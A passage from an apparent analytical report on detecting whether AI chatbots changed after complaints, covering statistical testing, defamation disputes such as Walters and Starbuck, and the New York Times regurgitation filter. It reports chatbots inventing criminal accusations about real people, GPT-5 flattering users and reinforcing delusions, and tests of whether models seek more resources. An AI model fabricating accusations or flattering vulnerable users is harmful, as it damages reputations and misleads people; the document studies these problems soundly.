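Luck alone would produce this result about once in 5,000 times, so the system very probably changed. (The test is one-sided, meaning that it counts only a fall in the rate.)

The chatbot may still make the accusation even if it doesn't appear in any of 200 runs. If the accusation now appears in a fraction r of answers, the probability that all 200 runs miss it is (1 − r)^200, which stays above 5% until r reaches about 1.5%. With that upper limit, if 100,000 people asked the question each month, as many as 1,500 of them could still be reading the accusation. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs, all without the accusation.

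These calculations treat the runs as independent, which they may not be. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that answers to paraphrases of the same question tend to resemble each other, and that this multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. At that extreme, 200 runs would count as about 67 independent ones. The example would then have roughly 4 hits in 67 runs before and none in 67 after. The result would no longer look conclusive, because p would rise to about 0.06 and the upper limit on the later rate to 4.4%. Kaplan also got readings up to about 3 percentage points apart from the same unmodified model on different servers, so it makes sense to spread the runs over several days.

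Choosing the question can introduce another error. Suppose a tester tries 50 questions a few times each and keeps the one with the most false answers. That question's high count is partly luck, so the count will tend to fall on retesting even if the chatbot hasn't changed. After choosing the question, the tester should measure the "before" rate with new runs.

Someone must also decide which answers repeat the accusation. "He embezzled money" clearly does, but "he has faced questions about the group's finances" might not. Graders often disagree. The two research assistants in the study by Kirgis and colleagues agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.52 between their overall scores. It helps to write the grading rule before the test, hide the dates from the graders and keep every reply so that others can regrade it.

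### Separating a patch from drift

Fisher's test can show that the system changed, but the cause might have been a general update that made the chatbot more careful about everybody. To check for that, the tester needs a comparison group of similar false answers that nobody has complained about. If the complaint concerns a radio host, the group might be false accusations against other radio hosts who are about as well known. The tester runs the prompts for the disputed answer and the comparison group on the same days and in the same way.

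If the rate of the accusation against the radio host falls from 6% to zero while the others fall from 6% to 5% on average, a patch is the more likely explanation. If they all fall close to zero, a general update is the better explanation, although the company might also have responded to the complaint with a broad fix for all false accusations.

If the complaint made no difference, the radio host's answer and the 19 comparison answers were all equally likely to fall furthest, so the host's answer had a 1 in 20 chance of doing so. This is true only if the 20 answers were alike to start with. People probably complain more about answers that come up often, and an answer with a 6% rate has further to fall than one with a 1% rate, so the tester should match the starting rates. The tester also has to keep the comparison answers secret until the study ends, or the company might patch them too.

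Rewording the question can help show whether a company blocked a specific query. If a false answer disappears for the exact wording in a complaint but still appears for paraphrases, that suggests a narrow block, because a general update would be unlikely to affect only that wording. For example, after Google removed its AI summaries for two queries about liver tests, similar questions could still bring one up. If daily tests show the false answer suddenly becoming less frequent the day after the company receives a letter, and weeks from any announced update, drift is an unlikely explanation.

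A tester can also compare the website with the API. If the accusation disappears from the website but the API still returns it, the company may have edited the website's system prompt or added a filter there. The two can differ even without a patch, so the tester needs answers recorded from both before the complaint. Even a very clear pattern is circumstantial evidence, and confirming that an employee made the change because of the complaint would require internal records or testimony.

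### How much hosted models have changed

Researchers have measured large changes in hosted models, though mostly on tasks that don't resemble making false accusations. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. For one task, they asked the models to think step by step and say whether a number was prime, using 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

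Critics, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, objected that GPT-4's behavior had changed without the model losing an ability. Much of the data in the paper supports them. The June version had stopped writing out the steps, and its average answer shrank from 638.3 characters to 3.9. It called 98.7% of the numbers composite, which is right about half the time when half the numbers are prime. Even the March version scored only 59.6% when the prompt did not ask for steps. The objection matters less in a dispute over a false answer, because a user reads the same accusation whether the model's ability or only its behavior changed.

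Chen and colleagues also found that GPT-4 answered fewer sensitive questions in June than in March. OpenAI may well have intended that change, but it presumably did not intend the answers about prime numbers to get worse. Comparing answers from two dates can reveal both kinds of change, but it doesn't show which changes were intended.

In later work, *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) tracked four GPT models for a longer period, the 18 months up to December 2025. They kept the prompts and test set the same and asked each model to predict band gaps, a property that affects how well a material conducts electricity. They measured how far each model's typical error differed from its own average over the period. The largest deviation was 9% for GPT-4, 13% for a model with extra training on the task, 19% for GPT-3.5 and 43% for GPT-4o. They traced the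 43% to a change in the API on 20 November 2024. The smaller figures may partly reflect ordinary randomness. They advise researchers to report exact version strings and test dates.

Kirgis and colleagues found an even sharper change when they compared GPT-5 API results from mid-August and early October 2025, using the same 14 opening prompts and 20-turn conversations. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much negative behavior, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, as positive behavior, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. In October the ratio was roughly reversed. The model name was gpt-5-chat-latest both times, but as Kaplan points out, the provider can switch a name like this to a new version.

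GPT-4o's results through the API were about the same on both dates. That makes it less likely that a difference in testing caused the reversal, though it can't show why GPT-5 changed. OpenAI was facing lawsuits and heavy press criticism over chatbots and vulnerable users at the time, and may have made the change in response or for other reasons.

None of these studies worked out the smallest change it could have detected. Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, designed a test in October 2026 to do that. The test has 30 questions, each in six wordings, for each of two traits, such as whether a model declines to expand its own resources. Each model answers every wording of every question twice. Any difference between a model's two sets of answers is noise, which averaged 0.6 percentage points on the resources questions.

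Kaplan then deliberately caused drift by training two small open models on medical advice and varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. On the two traits, the smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time ranged from about 3 points in steady models to about 11 in more variable ones. Most of the noise came from the models rather than the grading software, so adding questions improved the test more than a better grader would. When the test finds no change, its results include how large a change it could have missed.

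Detecting a change in a rare answer takes far more data. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version. Many false accusations may be about this rare, and few private plaintiffs will have saved thousands of replies from before they complained.

One of the models can reason in writing before it answers, and this setting also affected the results. After training on advice that was 75% harmful, the model showed no detectable change on the resources questions with reasoning on, but with reasoning off it gave the desired answer 30 percentage points less often than a version trained only on good advice. A tester who didn't record this setting could mistake a change in it for a patch. Kaplan did not test closed models or providers' updates, so the detection limits might differ for ChatGPT or Gemini.

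### A study that could count patches

None of these studies measured how often companies fix an answer after a lawsuit, and the earlier drift research that Kaplan reviews was done for other purposes. A study of how often this happens would have to start before anyone complained. Researchers could ask several chatbots routine questions about thousands of people and businesses, save the false and damaging answers, and measure how often each one comes up. They would then check court filings for lawsuits over any of those answers.

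For each suit, researchers would pick five other false answers that made similar accusations and that the same chatbot initially gave about as often. They would retest these and the answer that led to the suit a week, a month and six months later, using the chatbot's website and several wordings of each question. People would grade the replies without knowing the dates or which answer had led to a suit. The researchers would publish their definition of a patch before looking at any results.

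With six answers in each group, an unpatched disputed answer should fall furthest by chance one time in six. If companies patched a share s of the disputed answers, and a patched answer always fell furthest, the share of disputed answers that fell furthest would be s + (1 − s)/6. So if 50 out of 100 disputed answers fell furthest, the estimate would be 40 patched answers, give or take about 12.

Finding 100 suitable lawsuits could take many years, and some companies would have patched the answer after receiving a letter, before the suit was filed. Researchers could get results sooner by studying complaints. They could recruit people about whom a chatbot gives false answers, choose half of them at random to send the company a complaint, and ask the rest to wait. The random choice would remove the worry that people who complain have unusual cases. With 100 people in each group, researchers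 would easily detect a difference if 40% of the false answers disappeared after complaints and 10% disappeared without them, but they would probably miss a difference between 15% and 10%.

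## False statements about people: what changed after complaints

Until someone runs such a study, the evidence on false accusations comes from disputes that became public. Eight of them give some idea of what happens after a complaint.

| Dispute | False statement | First known notice | Suit or formal complaint | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood and OpenAI | Went to prison for bribery | Late March 2023 | None | Stopped |
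| Mark Walters and OpenAI | Embezzled from a gun-rights group | The suit itself | 5 June 2023 | Stopped, with no known fix |
| Jeffery Battle and Microsoft | Pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy | Unknown | 7 July 2023 | Unknown |
| Robby Starbuck and Meta | Took part in the Capitol riot | August 2024 | 29 April 2025 | Stopped in part |
| Robby Starbuck and Google | Admired a white supremacist; later, sexual assault and other crimes | 13 December 2023 | 22 October 2025 | Continued, he alleges |
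| Wolf River Electric and Google | Faced a suit by Minnesota's attorney general | Unknown | March 2025 | Stopped in part at most |
| Arve Hjalmar Holmen and OpenAI | Murdered two of his sons | Unknown | 20 March 2025 | Stopped |
| Marsha Blackburn and Google | Faced an accusation of sexual misconduct | 30 October 2025 | None | Stopped in part |

"Stopped" here means only that nobody is publicly known to have received the answer again.

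### Answers that stopped

Hood learned from constituents that ChatGPT listed him among the people found guilty in a bribery case at Note Printing Australia, his former employer. His lawyers wrote to OpenAI in late March 2023, and the company had reportedly not replied by 5 April (Prakash, 2023, *ChatGPT falsely accused a mayor of bribery*). Ars Technica reported in December 2024 that OpenAI had agreed to filter out the false statements within the 28 days the lawyers allowed. By then the block on his name kept ChatGPT from calling him a criminal, but also from identifying him as the whistleblower.

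Holmen, a Norwegian who was not a public figure, asked ChatGPT in August 2024 who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story included true details, such as his home town and the number and sex of his children. The privacy group noyb complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025. By noyb's own account, ChatGPT had already stopped calling him a murderer, because OpenAI had since let it search the web for information about people. OpenAI also said that the complaint concerned an older version and that search had made ChatGPT more accurate.

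Adding web search was a general update, so in Holmen's case the change counts as drift. A user who switches search off may still get the old story about him.

### Fixes that left gaps

Starbuck complained to Meta in August 2024 that its chatbot had said he was at the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. He alleged that Meta then blocked the chatbot from answering questions about him, but that its voice feature was still making false claims in April 2025, including that he had promoted Holocaust denial. He sued that month. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, then apologized on X and acknowledged, as companies rarely do in public, that Meta's earlier fix had not solved the underlying problem. A block on typed answers can miss a voice product that runs through different software.

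Meta and Starbuck settled the case in August 2025. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026) notes that the terms are undisclosed, though Meta reportedly agreed to hire Starbuck as a consultant on political bias in its AI. The public therefore doesn't know whether Meta found a better fix.

Google's fix for Wolf River Electric may have been incomplete because people worded their searches differently. Employees of the solar contractor discovered the false statement on 2 September 2024. The complaint served with Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025) quotes several versions of it. One summary said that the company was "currently facing" a suit by the attorney general. Another dated the suit to 2022, and a third listed Wolf River among solar lenders, although it does not lend money. Google's summaries cited real pages, including a press release about a suit against ten other parties.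 Wolf River alleges that none of the pages supported the claim. If so, the AI had probably combined them wrongly, and Google had no false page to remove.

Google said it "acted quickly to fix it" after learning of the problem, but PPC Land reported that a search for "wolf river electric complaint" still produced the claim on 11 November 2025. Google may have stopped the summary for some searches and missed others, as it did with the liver tests. An AI could also have misread news articles about the lawsuit, which by November contained the company's name alongside "lawsuit" and "Minnesota attorney general". Running the same searches every week from March onward might have shown which explanation was right.

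The public record doesn't show when Google fixed the error or first heard of it. A federal judge found that Google received the complaint on 14 March 2025, with a letter claiming $24.7 million in losses. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) explains that Google waited until June to move the case to federal court, well past the 30-day limit. The judge sent the case back to state court in January 2026 without deciding whether Google had defamed anyone.

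Microsoft's Bing made a comparable mistake by combining true statements about two men. Jeffery Battle teaches about aerospace, while Jeffrey Battle pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy and levying war against the United States. Bing's summary introduced the teacher, then attributed the other man's 18-year sentence to him in a sentence beginning with "However". *Defamation in the AI Age* (Lambert, 2025) recounts that the teacher sued for $25 million. In October 2024 the court sent the dispute to arbitration, which is usually private, so evidence of what Microsoft changed may never become public.

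### Starbuck's complaints to Google

The longest alleged run of false answers after a company was notified is in Starbuck's suit against Google. In *Complaint*, Starbuck (2025) says he first alerted the company on 13 December 2023, in posts on X that tagged its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Bard had called him an admirer of the white supremacist Richard Spencer and written arguments for executing him. A Google employee who had tested Bard contacted him that day, and he emailed her the details. Ten weeks later she wrote that she had tried to help but couldn't, and had resigned.

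The 22 statements in the suit all date from after Starbuck's lawyers sent their letters in the summer of 2025. None repeats the Spencer story, though Starbuck alleges more generally that Google's AI still linked him to extremists. A Google spokesperson told reporters in October 2025 that most of his claims concerned Bard errors that Google had addressed in 2023, and that a creative user can get a chatbot to say something misleading. Google may well have stopped its AI from repeating the Spencer story, but that would not answer a suit over statements made in 2025, long after Google had retired the Bard name.

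The newer answers show that it can be hard to patch one falsehood at a time, because the supposed accusers had different names in different conversations, among them Brittany McPhail, Heather Montgomery and Jessica Carter. A filter for any one of those names would have missed the rest. Blocking Starbuck's own name would have caught nearly all of the answers, but it would also have withheld true information about a public figure.

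According to Starbuck, one invented source did recur, a Rolling Stone article about him that appeared in answers from two Google products on 14, 15 and 21 August and again on 1 October. That would be a striking coincidence if the conversations were independent, but a user may have mentioned the article in a question. The complaint quotes many answers without their prompts, so Google's logs could matter a great deal.

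Most of the 22 statements came from Gemma, a Google model that also produced a false story about Blackburn, a US senator from Tennessee. She wrote to Pichai on 30 October 2025 that Gemma had invented an accusation of non-consensual acts involving a state trooper. Within days Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. Google said it had never intended Gemma as a consumer tool for factual questions and would keep the model available to developers through the API.

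Google publishes Gemma's weights, so anyone who has downloaded them can keep running that version even if Google later changes its website or patches the model. This gives Starbuck an unusual advantage. If he recorded which version of Gemma he used and with what settings, an expert could run the same model thousands of times and measure how often it produces accusations against him. An expert couldn't test his claims about Gemini this way unless Google saved the old versions and a court ordered access, because Google doesn't publish Gemini's weights.

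### What decided the Walters case

Walters lost even though nobody disputed that ChatGPT had generated the accusation. The saved conversation also helped OpenAI, because it included warning signs that a screenshot of the accusation alone would have left out. ChatGPT had responded that it could not open the link, and its first accusation was against an unnamed treasurer. Walters's name appeared only on the next attempt.

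What Riehl already knew weakened the claim more. He sat on the foundation's board, had the real lawsuit in front of him and knew that Walters had never managed the group's money. The judge found that Riehl had established within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false. OpenAI acknowledged Riehl's testimony that he had at one point suspected ChatGPT might be describing a different lawsuit, which it had found in files closed to the public, but argued that no reasonable user could have read the answer that way.

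Both sides relied on ChatGPT's disclaimers. OpenAI pointed to its terms of use and to a line under the text box saying that ChatGPT might produce inaccurate information about people. Walters replied that the warnings proved OpenAI knew it was spreading falsehoods, and compared the company to a neighborhood gossip who admits that a story may not be true. He also cited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had said that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anybody on Earth.

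The judge sided with OpenAI. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew this particular statement was false, and knowing that a system sometimes makes mistakes was not enough. He could not prove ordinary negligence either. Lambert notes that Walters offered no testimony, documents or expert report to show it, while OpenAI's expert described the company's efforts to reduce errors. Walters also testified that the answer had not harmed him, which rebutted any presumption of damage.

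Outsiders can examine this evidence more closely than the evidence in most such disputes. In April 2025, Judge Cason unsealed the parts of the record she had sealed in November 2024 (Cason, 2025). A New York University law clinic had requested the unsealing, and neither side objected.

The claim would probably have failed even if someone had reproduced the accusation. The log already proved that ChatGPT had made the accusation, and a later copy could not have changed what Riehl believed on 3 May. A copy also would not have shown that other people had read the accusation, since few users would have typed in the address of that complaint. Evidence of a high rate of false answers to simple questions such as "Who is Mark Walters?" would have been more useful, because many people might ask them. The most valuable evidence would have shown that another reader received the accusation after OpenAI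 had learned of it.

### Why answers that continue after notice matter

Courts normally judge a publisher's fault by what it knew when it published. Quinn Emanuel points out that this makes it hard for plaintiffs to rely on a company's later refusal to correct a statement. If a newspaper prints a false article on Monday and gets a complaint on Tuesday, the complaint doesn't show what the newspaper knew on Monday. But a chatbot writes a new answer each time somebody asks. If each answer counts as a separate publication, what matters is what the company knew on the day of that answer, and an earlier complaint can show that it already knew about the error.

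Starbuck's suit rests on this theory. In July 2026 the Delaware judge, Adams, accepted that it could support a finding of actual malice (Adams, 2026, *Opinion*). She distinguished Starbuck's case from that of Walters, who had no evidence of prior notice. Google objected that Starbuck had not disclosed what the letters said or explained how Google could have solved the problem. Adams replied that Starbuck did not need to do either at that stage.

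To win at trial, the plaintiff will need clear and convincing evidence that the people responsible for the answers acted with actual malice. A letter that sat unread in the legal department might not be enough, although Adams left open whether that department shares responsibility for policing the AI. The plaintiff also has to show that someone else received the statements. When plaintiffs ask a chatbot about themselves, the reply can prove that the problem continues, but it doesn't by itself prove publication to a third party. Inforrm, a media-law blog, adds that the size of the audience may be hard to establish because answers vary so much between users.

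Wolf River would need to prove only negligence if the court treats it as a private company. It also alleges that customers believed the summaries and cancelled contracts. If Google knew of the error and did not correct its answers to obvious variations of the search, a jury could find that careless without deciding whether anyone at Google doubted the statement. Benesch's *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026) advises plaintiffs to look for this combination of repeated errors, earlier notice and failure to correct.

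Fixing the answer quickly removes much of this evidence along with the harm. Suppose that 1,000 people a month read a false accusation and the victim complains after six months. If the company fixes it in three days, about 100 people read it after the complaint. If the company waits another six months, 6,000 do. In both cases, another 6,000 people read it before the complaint, but a claim based on those readers has the same problem as Walters's, because the company did not know about the accusation then. Quinn Emanuel warns AI companies that "Ignoring notice is a bad fact" and tells them to set up a procedure for complaints.

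An incomplete fix is riskier for the company because it shows that the company could do something about the problem. If the chatbot then repeats the accusation, the question becomes whether the company tested its fix and kept watching for new versions of it. A company that did both and still missed a few answers can fairly argue that it was careful.

German courts may give complainants a quicker remedy. In the Munich publishers' case, the court issued a preliminary injunction on 28 May 2026, about five weeks after the hearing, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. Google said it would appeal and told Ars Technica that the overwhelming majority of its AI summaries are accurate, ASIS International reported.

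### Blocking an answer and correcting the data

In Holmen's complaint, noyb asked the regulator to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model. The General Data Protection Regulation, the European privacy law that also applies in Norway, requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to correct or erase it when it is wrong. noyb argues that a disclaimer about mistakes doesn't excuse a company from this duty. It also argues that the false story may remain inside the model after ChatGPT stops displaying it, and that Holmen has no way to check.

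In April 2024, noyb complained to Austria's regulator that ChatGPT kept giving a public figure the wrong date of birth. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date in the model. It said it could block answers to prompts containing the person's name, but that would also hide everything else about the person.

What a company must do to comply depends largely on whether a model's weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that they do not, although a model's answers may. On that view, a company can comply by controlling what the chatbot says. But in December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's national regulators, said that regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous, partly by assessing how likely it is that someone could extract the data.

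noyb's argument is strongest for a fact such as a date of birth, which has one right value that a company could in principle teach the model. It is harder to apply to the murder story. As with the accusation against Walters, there may be no stored record to delete, only a tendency to invent crimes for people the model knows little about. Web search reduces that tendency by giving the model something true to read. But noyb is right that this leaves Holmen relying on OpenAI to keep search working, and he can't inspect the model himself.

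A strict duty to correct a model could also prevent a later court from testing how often the model had produced the false story, unless the company kept a copy of the old weights.

### Fixes before and after a suit

The clearest fixes came before any suit. OpenAI reportedly filtered the claims about Hood after a private letter, and Starbuck says Meta restricted answers about him months before he sued. Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio after a senator's letter, but Starbuck had sued over the same model eight days before the letter, so Google may have been responding to both. Meta promised further work after Starbuck sued, but the settlement kept the result private. The date of Google's fix for Wolf River is not public.

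None of the eight disputes clearly shows a company waiting until it was sued to fix an answer. But these disputes are weak evidence about companies in general, because complaints that get a quick and complete fix rarely reach a court or a newspaper. Hood's complaint became public only because his lawyers announced their threat to sue while they were still waiting for a reply. Disputes that end in lawsuits therefore tend to make companies look slower to fix false answers than they are.

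## The New York Times case: a filter against repeated text

The defamation disputes mostly involved one person's complaint at a time, but the newspapers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement complain about millions of articles. One of OpenAI's measures against copying is a filter that checks its models' answers for text from their training data. Users should receive fewer copied passages once such a filter is running, so an estimate of how often ChatGPT copied articles depends on which months it covers. OpenAI has not disclosed when it turned the filter on.

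### Exhibit J and the "rare bug"

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023. Its complaint gave examples, many of them collected in Exhibit J, of OpenAI's technology reproducing passages of articles almost word for word. OpenAI responded in a blog post on 8 January 2024, calling regurgitation a "rare bug" that it was "working to drive to zero" (Fortune, 2024). It also wrote there that the Times was "not telling the full story". It accused the newspaper of putting article excerpts into its prompts, and of either telling the model to repeat them or choosing the worst results from many attempts, according to a report from The Verge in Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims NYT Tricked ChatGPT Into Copying Its Articles*. In its February 2024 motion to dismiss, which appears in HackerNoon's *Because It Cannot Sue ChatGPT for Mimicry*, OpenAI called regurgitation a "fringe" behavior.

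Even if OpenAI is right about the prompts, a model that can continue an article word for word for several paragraphs has almost certainly memorized it. Exhibit J is therefore good evidence that the model could reproduce articles in 2023, but poor evidence of how often ordinary users received copied text, especially while the failed attempts remain in dispute.

Outside tests partly support OpenAI on this. *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* (2024) describes experiments on three sets of about 100 Times articles. Giving a model a longer opening did not necessarily make it copy more, and articles were hard to extract unless their text appeared many times in the training data. The articles a model repeats most readily are probably the ones that other websites quoted most.

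The Times and the other news publishers suing OpenAI, who file jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), say that OpenAI also searched its API logs for the Exhibit J examples shortly after the complaint. Redactions hide what it found. The choice of logs suggests that the examples came through the API. If they did, the conversations that both sides later counted can't show how common such results were there, because those conversations came from ChatGPT.

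### Project Giraffe

Internally, OpenAI called its work on regurgitation Project Giraffe. Most of what the public knows about it comes from a motion that the news plaintiffs filed on 9 July 2026, asking the court to penalize OpenAI for its handling of evidence. The publishers rely heavily on Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee who testified on the company's behalf, but much of his testimony is redacted.

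According to News Plaintiffs, the work began in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release. After the release, staff collected tens of millions of real conversations, and by June 2023 they had a set of 78 million with personal details removed. They also built software to search the training data for the publishers' articles. They kept the Times passages it found that a model was likely to repeat and discarded those below a certain threshold. Other software ran tests, which OpenAI called evaluations. Some of this work took place in May and June 2023, shortly after the Times wrote to OpenAI objecting to the use of its articles, and more followed in 2024.

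OpenAI says Project Giraffe was meant to find ways to stop its models from inadvertently repeating copyrighted works, according to a news report quoted on Currier's ethics blog. The plaintiffs describe it as an effort to identify and block infringing outputs, according to *Judge Seeks Clarity On OpenAI's 'Project Giraffe' For IP Suit* (Moreno, 2026). Both descriptions could easily fit the same work. OpenAI's lawyers told the court that the tests addressed a question closely related to the publishers' but not the same.

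OpenAI explained the filter in September 2026, in a motion against book authors whose suit the court is handling together with the newspapers'. OpenAI (2026) lists it as the last of four safeguards. First, the company removes repeated passages from the training data, which it has done since at least 2019. It also adjusts the training process to discourage memorization and trains models to refuse requests for copyrighted text. The filter is a "fail-safe" for whatever gets past the other three. OpenAI considered it infeasible to compare every answer with all of the training data, so it used a Bloom filter and loaded it only with sequences that its models had been more likely to repeat in internal tests.

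The two accounts fit together, because a filter of this kind would need passages like those staff kept from the Times because a model was likely to repeat them. However, OpenAI's motion does not mention Project Giraffe when describing the filter. A filter built this way will miss any passage that the tests failed to flag. The tests could also be valuable evidence, since they would show which articles OpenAI expected its models to copy. The publishers asked for the tests that OpenAI ran after the litigation began, but the court refused and left them free to ask again.

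### When OpenAI switched the filter on

The July motion comes close to giving a date. The publishers write that OpenAI created a filter that "could be used to block the regurgitation of copyrighted content". Their next sentence begins "Specifically, after OpenAI was sued," and the rest of it is redacted. The redacted words might describe switching the filter on, testing it, or adding the Times's articles to it. It is also unclear which lawsuit "sued" refers to, because book authors sued OpenAI several months before the Times did.

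Other evidence narrows the period. In March 2026 the court ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million conversations, including the set of 78 million. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), all of them date from before OpenAI implemented the filter. If so, the filter was not yet running at the time of the last of the 78 million conversations, which took place in June 2023 at the latest. *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* reported in December 2024 that GPT models were using refusals and output filters to avoid reproducing articles verbatim. Wei and colleagues also suspected a filter that year. OpenAI therefore probably switched the filter on between the first half of 2023 and late 2024. The Times sued roughly in the middle of that period.

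Lawyers seem to have been involved in the project. The publishers cite OpenAI's list of confidential legal documents, which includes an item with a redacted name that was "prepared at the direction of" the outside lawyers now defending the company. That would make sense if OpenAI was preparing for lawsuits, but a company may also ask lawyers for copyright advice before anyone sues.

Project Giraffe started 19 months before the Times sued, so the filter did not begin as a response to the suit. OpenAI could still have built it before the suit and switched it on only afterward. An internal record of the launch date would help settle this, and it would also let each side's experts separate the conversations that came before the filter from those that came after.

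### The 88 million conversations

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles discovery in the case, issued the order for the 88 million conversations (the 78 million and a separate set of 10 million) on 9 March 2026. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, called the conversations "recently discovered". The order was short, and Wang said she would explain her reasons in a later opinion.

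Her reasons for an earlier order are public. In November 2025, she required OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Anderson Kill's *OpenAI's Discovery Dispute* (2025) says they cover December 2022 through November 2024. OpenAI had offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works, which it said would better protect users' privacy. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that Wang concluded a complete analysis required the whole sample, including conversations that seemed irrelevant. Under OpenAI's plan, the publishers could not have looked for copied passages that its search terms had missed. The same reasoning would apply to the 88 million.

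OpenAI had opposed producing the larger sets, telling the court that they were incomplete and unrepresentative and would be a massive burden to produce. It also said they were not a new source of data, because the conversations came from "the same universe" as the sample of 20 million. In May 2026 it added that the publishers had been able to inspect the set of 78 million since April 2025, among the training data it had made available to them. The publishers replied that this made no sense, given how hard OpenAI had fought to avoid producing the set.

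The two collections cover different periods, though OpenAI may be right that the conversations came from the same pool. The sample of 20 million spans two years in which ChatGPT's use grew quickly, so probably only a small part of it comes from the early months. If a tenth did, the sample would contain 2 million early conversations, and the set compiled by June 2023 would contain 39 times as many. That makes the older set much more useful for measuring how often ChatGPT copied articles before the filter.

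The Times had wanted to study changes over time from the start. The Decoder reported that the newspaper asked for 120 million conversations partly to see how the number of incidents had changed over 23 months. The smaller sample contained about one copied news passage per month, too few to show a trend from month to month. At the same rate, a sample of 120 million would have contained about six per month.

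### The rates argued in September 2026

OpenAI made the low rate of copying central to two motions it filed on 4 September 2026, one against the publishers and one against the book authors. The table's rates from the plaintiffs' experts are also as OpenAI reported them.

| Whose expert | Works searched for | Copied passages found | Rate per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All the publishers' articles | 24 in 20 million | 1.2 |
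| The Times and the Daily News group | Their articles | Not given | 1.1 |
| Ziff Davis | Its articles | Not given | 0.2 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | Its articles | Not given | 0.08 |
| The Intercept | Its articles | Not given | 0.02 |
| OpenAI | The authors' books | 14 in 20 million | 0.7 |
| Book authors | Their books | 31 in 108 million | 0.3 |

OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that the publishers' own experts found "similarly minute" rates. The rates differ more than that phrase suggests, partly because the smaller publishers own far fewer articles for ChatGPT to copy.

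The experts probably also searched different sets of conversations. One copied passage in 20 million conversations is a rate of 0.05 per million, so the Intercept's expert must have searched more than 20 million to get 0.02. That expert probably searched the same 108 million conversations as the authors, which combine the 20 million sample and the 88 million. The rate of 1.1 per million for the Times and the Daily News group must come from a smaller set, because at that rate 108 million conversations would have contained about 119 copied passages. The opening expert reports on all sides listed only 68 alleged cases, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*.

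OpenAI's main figure is based on 24 cases in the sample. Allowing only for chance, the true rate in the conversations the sample represents could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.8 per million. The publishers also argue that deletions and substitutions distorted the sample, and they have asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on it.

The copied passages were short. The longest verbatim passages of news text that OpenAI mentions were 29 and 43 words. Twelve of the 14 book passages were 32 words or fewer, and the other two were 67 and 122 words. The news count covers only verbatim copying, not close paraphrases. A Bloom filter is designed to stop verbatim copying, so for the months after OpenAI switched on the filter, the count mostly measures what the filter missed.

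### What one rate over two years can show

OpenAI's motion gives each expert's result as a single rate, without separating the conversations before the filter from those after it. Suppose that a share w of the 20 million conversations came before the filter. If the rate of copying was b before the filter and a after it, the overall rate is:

overall rate = w × b + (1 − w) × a

The overall rate here is 1.2 per million. If the filter stopped all copying, the earlier rate would be 1.2 per million divided by the share of conversations that came before the filter. That is 2.4 per million if half the conversations came before it, and 12 per million if a tenth did. The same 24 cases are also consistent with a filter that made no difference.

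The dates of the 24 conversations would be much more informative. If a quarter of the sample came before the filter and the filter did nothing, about 6 of the 24 should fall in that quarter. If 18 fell there instead, the rate would have been 3.6 per million before the filter and 0.4 after it. A ninefold drop would be strong evidence of a change, but the filter might not account for all of it, because OpenAI was also improving its training against regurgitation throughout 2023 and 2024.

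The 88 million older conversations allow a rough comparison without those dates. If all 68 alleged news cases came from the 108 million conversations, and OpenAI's expert found 24 of them in the sample of 20 million, then the other 44 came from the 88 million. That is 0.5 per million, less than half the sample's rate of 1.2. For books, subtracting OpenAI's 14 cases from the authors' 31 leaves 17, or about 0.2 per million, compared with 0.7 in the sample.

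If the filter had hidden a great deal of copying, the older conversations should show a much higher rate than the sample of 20 million, but by these figures their rate is lower. The calculation is crude, though, because it combines counts from experts who may have defined copying differently. The older conversations may also come from models that had memorized less. ChatGPT didn't fetch web pages in any of them, whereas some of the copying in the sample may come from pages it had just read. The filter would probably not stop much of that copying, since OpenAI loaded it with text from the training data.

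A judge also can't infer much from a low rate per conversation about how often ChatGPT copied text for users who wanted an article, because most people ask it about something else. If one conversation in 10,000 concerned a particular article from one of these publishers, the sample would contain 2,000 such conversations, and 24 copies would be 1.2% of them. The total number of copies matters too. News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI has moved tens of billions of conversations into compressed storage since the suit began. At 1.2 per million, 10 billion conversations would contain about 12,000 copied passages. OpenAI can still fairly argue that 12,000 passages of a few dozen words each would not replace anyone's newspaper subscription.

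### Tests designed to make the models copy

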